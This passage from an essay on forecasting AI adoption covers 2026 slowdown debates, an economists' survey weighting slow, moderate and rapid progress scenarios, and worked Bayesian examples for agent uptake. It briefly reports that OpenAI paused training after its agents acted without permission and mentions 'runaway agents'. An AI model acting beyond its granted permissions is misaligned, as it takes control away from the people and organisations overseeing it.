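In September, after the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and stronger safety oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for greater caution. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further in November, calling for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

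The companies have continued to release stronger models, though a company can sincerely favour a coordinated slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before the stock market debut of Anthropic, which competes with it for business customers. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described "an incredible feeling of urgency" when he announced the training pause in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He said OpenAI also had to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

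The American government hasn't organised a general slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to the Associated Press, Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Yet his administration had shut foreign users out of Fable and Mythos in June, so opposition to a slowdown doesn't rule out sudden restrictions on particular models.

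A forecaster can handle this by giving a slowdown its own probability. The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

The estimate would be 56% with a 10% chance of a slowdown and 40% with a 50% chance. The companies' behaviour since October and the government's position both suggest that a coordinated slowdown is unlikely soon, though a serious incident could quickly make one more likely.

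### Does the race speed up deployment or hold it back?

The 2026 releases mostly support the view that competition brings deployment forward. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too capable for general sale but sold a version with safeguards nine weeks later. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within two months. If competition produces a model six months earlier and safety work then delays it by two, customers still get it four months sooner.

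The opposing argument is that competition to build more capable models now creates the dangers that hold deployment back. The cyber skills that led to the restrictions came from general improvements in coding, which also make agents more useful. OpenAI paused work because its agents had acted without permission, and the American government intervened because it feared what others might do with Anthropic's models. More capable agents could cause more serious incidents, and safeguards built in a hurry may be less effective.

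Both arguments can be right about different stages. A developer under competitive pressure may release a model within weeks, while a finance director who has read about runaway agents keeps requiring a clerk to approve the agent's actions for another year. In that case the race would speed up release and adoption but slow the move to letting agents act on their own. VentureBeat's surveys are weak evidence of this, because the two samples may not be comparable.

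The short delays of 2026 are also a poor guide to the worst case, since none of these incidents led to lasting restrictions on ordinary users. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that safety problems delay the next important model by one month and a 10% chance that a disaster delays it by two years. The median delay is one month, but the average is 3.3 months. The median is probably good enough for a company choosing when to start a pilot, but a company that plans to dismiss its clerks when the model arrives also needs to consider the two-year delay.

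## The economists' survey: combining capability scenarios with adoption data

The average delay of 3.3 months weights each possible delay by its probability. Forecasters can handle a dispute about milestones in the same way, without settling whether AI will automate its own research in 2027. They can assign a probability to each of several paths of AI progress, forecast adoption on each path and take the weighted average. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the American economy.

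### Three paths to 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts (who worked at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They also forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario in turn.

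The scenarios describe what AI can do about as cheaply and reliably as a professional. If progress is slow, AI handles roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and runs errands of up to an hour as well as a competent assistant. If progress is moderate, AI handles almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and executives can hand it multi-day projects involving suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems. If progress is rapid, no freelance programmer, bookkeeper or paralegal can outperform it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep companies from using these abilities.

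On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The other groups' averages were similar, with rapid progress ranging from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public. Individuals differed much more than the group averages did. The middle half of economists gave slow progress probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%.

The economists estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose a given scenario more often than the others. This avoids the mistake in the earlier LEAP paper, which presented expected shares of the panel's votes as probabilities. But the economists also saw an early LEAP result, in which experts expected 47.9% of panellists to choose moderate progress. That figure may have influenced their own estimate of 47.4% for moderate progress, although their estimate for rapid progress was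 well away from LEAP's 22.3%.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers for experience and continent made little difference to the main results.

### What economists expect on each path

A forecaster combines the scenarios with this formula:

expected outcome = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × expected outcome in that scenario

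For annual growth in the five years to 2030, the formula gives 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3%, or 2.5%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts, with the formula's results in the last column. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
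| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| Work hours with generative AI, start of 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |

The formula is exact for averages but not for medians, so the last two columns needn't agree. They differ most for work hours, the only measure of adoption in the table. A median doesn't depend on how high the most extreme outcomes are, so an economist who expects very heavy use only if progress is rapid may give an overall median that doesn't reflect that possibility at all.

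The median economist expected people to use AI in less than a quarter of work hours by 2030, even in a scenario where it outperforms bookkeepers and programmers. Economists most often attributed such modest effects to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification and personal computers as precedents. One respondent expected "costly retooling, brittle deployment in complex domains".

Readers can easily miss the condition in a conditional forecast. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) has no condition in its headline, although the article attributes the largest effects to the fastest scenarios. The economists' figure of 55% participation in 2050 is conditional on a scenario to which they gave a 14% probability, so it is not their overall prediction.

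A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate a cause. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. They apply the 4.2-percentage-point difference between the slow and rapid forecasts of participation to 270 million people. But they warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than AI progress. Similarly, if companies adopt more agents in the rapid scenario, part of the reason could be an investment boom that also paid for the better models.

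### Disagreement about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and split up the variance. For growth in the five years to 2030, the result was:

| Source of variance | Share |
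|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5%, and almost all of that is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) wrongly attributes this share to disagreement about AI capabilities. Disagreement among the economists makes up 16.4% of the variance, and only about a fiftieth of that concerns the scenarios. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about scenarios for 0.2%.

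The method could have given the opposite answer, as Karger and colleagues show with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance, with growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. In this example, differences between scenarios make up 89% of the variance, because both forecasters think rapid progress would greatly increase growth. The real economists' growth forecasts differed by only 1.3 percentage points between slow and rapid progress, while their own low and high forecasts were typically three points apart.

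The calculation counts one dispute about capability, whether progress will be slow or moderate, as disagreement about effects. It merges those two scenarios because respondents gave low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and overall. Economists differed widely on whether to expect slow or moderate progress, but merging the two seems to matter little. The spread of their answers implies a standard deviation of roughly 32 percentage points in the probability of slow progress, and growth is 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow. The dispute would therefore contribute about (0.32 × 0.6)², or 0.04, to a total variance of 2.2, which is less than 2%.

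LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which provides a rough check. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. The median overall forecast of growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both. The two groups contained different people, but a higher chance of rapid progress evidently didn't require a different growth forecast.

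### Applying the formula to agents

The survey didn't ask about agents separately, so the inputs here are invented. Suppose that 45% of large firms would be scaling agents in 2028 if AI progress is slow, 60% if it is moderate and 80% if it is rapid. With the economists' weights, rounded to 39%, 47% and 14%, the expected share is

0.39 × 45% + 0.47 × 60% + 0.14 × 80% = 57%

Suppose a second forecaster thinks rapid progress is twice as likely. The weight on rapid progress rises to 28%, the other two weights shrink proportionally, to 33% and 39%, and the expected share becomes 61%. The two forecasters may seriously disagree about the future of AI, but their adoption forecasts differ by four points, which is about the sampling error for large organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey. They would differ more if they disagreed about ordinary business conditions. If only 50% of large firms would be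 scaling agents under moderate progress, the first forecaster's result would fall to 52%.

Changing the weight on the rapid scenario shifts the weighted average by the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the rapid outcome and the average of the others. Here that is 0.14 × (80 − 53), or a little under four points. The gap can't be very large for adoption in 2028, because many of the firms that will be scaling agents by then are already scaling or piloting them with models now on sale. A capability that arrives in 2029 can affect the 2028 figure only through companies that prepare for it.

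Adoption data can also show whether the conditional forecasts are reasonable. If the odds that a large organisation in McKinsey's survey is scaling agents keep growing at the previous year's rate, the share will rise from 40% in 2026 to about 68% in 2028. A forecaster who predicts 57% therefore expects growth to slow and should have a reason, for example that the remaining firms have the most incompatible records.

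### When the milestone matters a great deal

The weights matter more when the outcomes are far apart. Suppose that in 2028, 3% of large firms would let agents pay invoices without approval if progress is slow, 8% if it is moderate and 50% if it is rapid. These figures are also invented, and the 50% depends on much better models quickly persuading finance directors and auditors to allow this, which people who expect slow diffusion would dispute.

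| Weight on rapid progress | Firms scaling agents | Firms letting agents pay without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 55% | 9% |
| 14% | 57% | 12% |
| 28% | 61% | 18% |
| 60% | 69% | 32% |

A forecaster who agrees with the AI Futures Project that automated research will probably arrive in 2027 might choose a weight close to the one in the last row. Compared with the economists' weight, this raises the forecast of adoption by about a fifth and nearly triples the forecast of unapproved payments.

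Some decisions depend on a single scenario and hardly at all on the average. Suppose a company is considering a long contract for people to process invoices. The contract would lose it €10 million if progress is rapid and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is €1.4 million if rapid progress has a weight of 14% and €2.8 million if the weight is 28%, so the company's decision depends on the dispute about the milestone.

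The choice of scenario can also matter more at distant dates. Economists' forecasts of participation under slow and rapid progress differ by 2.2 points in 2030 and 4.2 points in 2050. The economists are less certain about 2050, too. Participation is 62% today, and under rapid progress the pooled forecast gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that it will be below 45% in 2050. A government designing a pension system for 2050 therefore has much more reason to care about the 14% than a company planning its 2028 software budget.

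### Updating the weights

As new figures come out, a forecaster can revise the weights with Bayes' rule. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if progress is rapid than if it isn't. Suppose a survey in 2027 finds that at least 55% of large firms are scaling agents, a result the forecaster had thought 45% likely if progress was rapid and 15% likely otherwise. The ratio is 3, so the odds of rapid progress rise from 0.163 (14:86) to 0.488, a probability of 33%. If the result is equally likely under slow and moderate progress, the probability of slow progress falls to 30% and that of moderate progress to 37%.

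With the old conditional forecasts, these weights give an expected share of 62% in 2028. But the survey also makes some of those forecasts untenable. If 55% of large firms are scaling agents in 2027, the forecaster can hardly keep expecting 45% in 2028 under slow progress. Suppose the forecaster raises the three conditional forecasts to 60%, 67% and 82%. The expected share is then 66% with the old weights and 70% with the new ones. The survey therefore changes the forecast more by measuring adoption than by indicating how fast AI is progressing.

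High adoption is ambiguous evidence because companies may simply adopt faster than expected in every scenario. For example, the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI would reach about 18% at the start of 2030 if its odds kept growing at the recent rate. That is between the economists' forecasts for moderate and rapid progress. A forecaster could respond by raising the chance of rapid progress or by concluding that the economists had underestimated diffusion in all three scenarios. More data on hours won't settle which is right, but tests of what the models can do might. METR's finding that Anthropic's research had sped up is more direct evidence about the scenarios, and it appeared nine months after the survey closed.

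The likelihood ratio must also account for how the evidence was collected. The Census Bureau's broader question of 2025 would have raised measured AI use under any scenario, so the ratio for that jump should be close to 1. Two surveys of similar companies also aren't independent evidence. Applying a ratio of 3 twice would raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 59%, which is far too much if the second survey mostly repeats the first.

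### Vague scenarios and missing precedents

Each scenario combines abilities that may not arrive together. The rapid-progress scenario, for example, includes robots that can wash dishes and repair plumbing in any home in the world. AI could reach a scenario's coding abilities much earlier than its robotic ones. While the survey was still open, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tidy tasks, already longer than the eight-hour programming jobs in the slow scenario. If AI does all bookkeeping in 2030 but robots still struggle in kitchens, a panel might reasonably call that moderate progress.

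The economists' 14% is therefore partly about robots, even when it is used in a forecast about agents. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, but they think this had a limited effect on their results. For forecasts about agents, though, it would be better to define the scenarios by something closer to office work, such as whether a model can complete a week-long project four times out of five.

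The rapid scenario has no close precedent, since electricity and computers never outperformed people across most kinds of mental work. Economists were therefore less certain about it, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for growth to 2030, compared with 1.4 points if progress isn't rapid. They may still have stayed too close to the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. We probably won't learn how accurate their forecasts for rapid progress are, because those forecasts can be scored only if rapid progress happens, and the economists estimated an 86% chance that it won't.

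### When adoption pays for capability

Customers' payments help AI companies buy chips and hire researchers, so adoption affects which capability scenario happens. The formula allows for this because it doesn't assume that adoption and progress are independent. Forecasters make mistakes when they change one input and leave the others alone.

Suppose that rapid progress has a 20% chance if spending on agents keeps growing quickly through 2027 and an 8% chance if it stalls, and that the two spending outcomes are equally likely. The overall chance of rapid progress is then 14%. If spending stalls, the forecaster should lower that chance to 8%, because AI developers will have less revenue to fund new models. The forecaster should also expect fewer firms to be scaling agents in each scenario.

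The link also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. A forecaster might give rapid progress more weight because of the AI Futures Project's early, revenue-based date for an Automated Coder, and then expect higher revenue because rapid progress seems more likely. That revenue forecast would rest on the same revenue growth that produced the early date.
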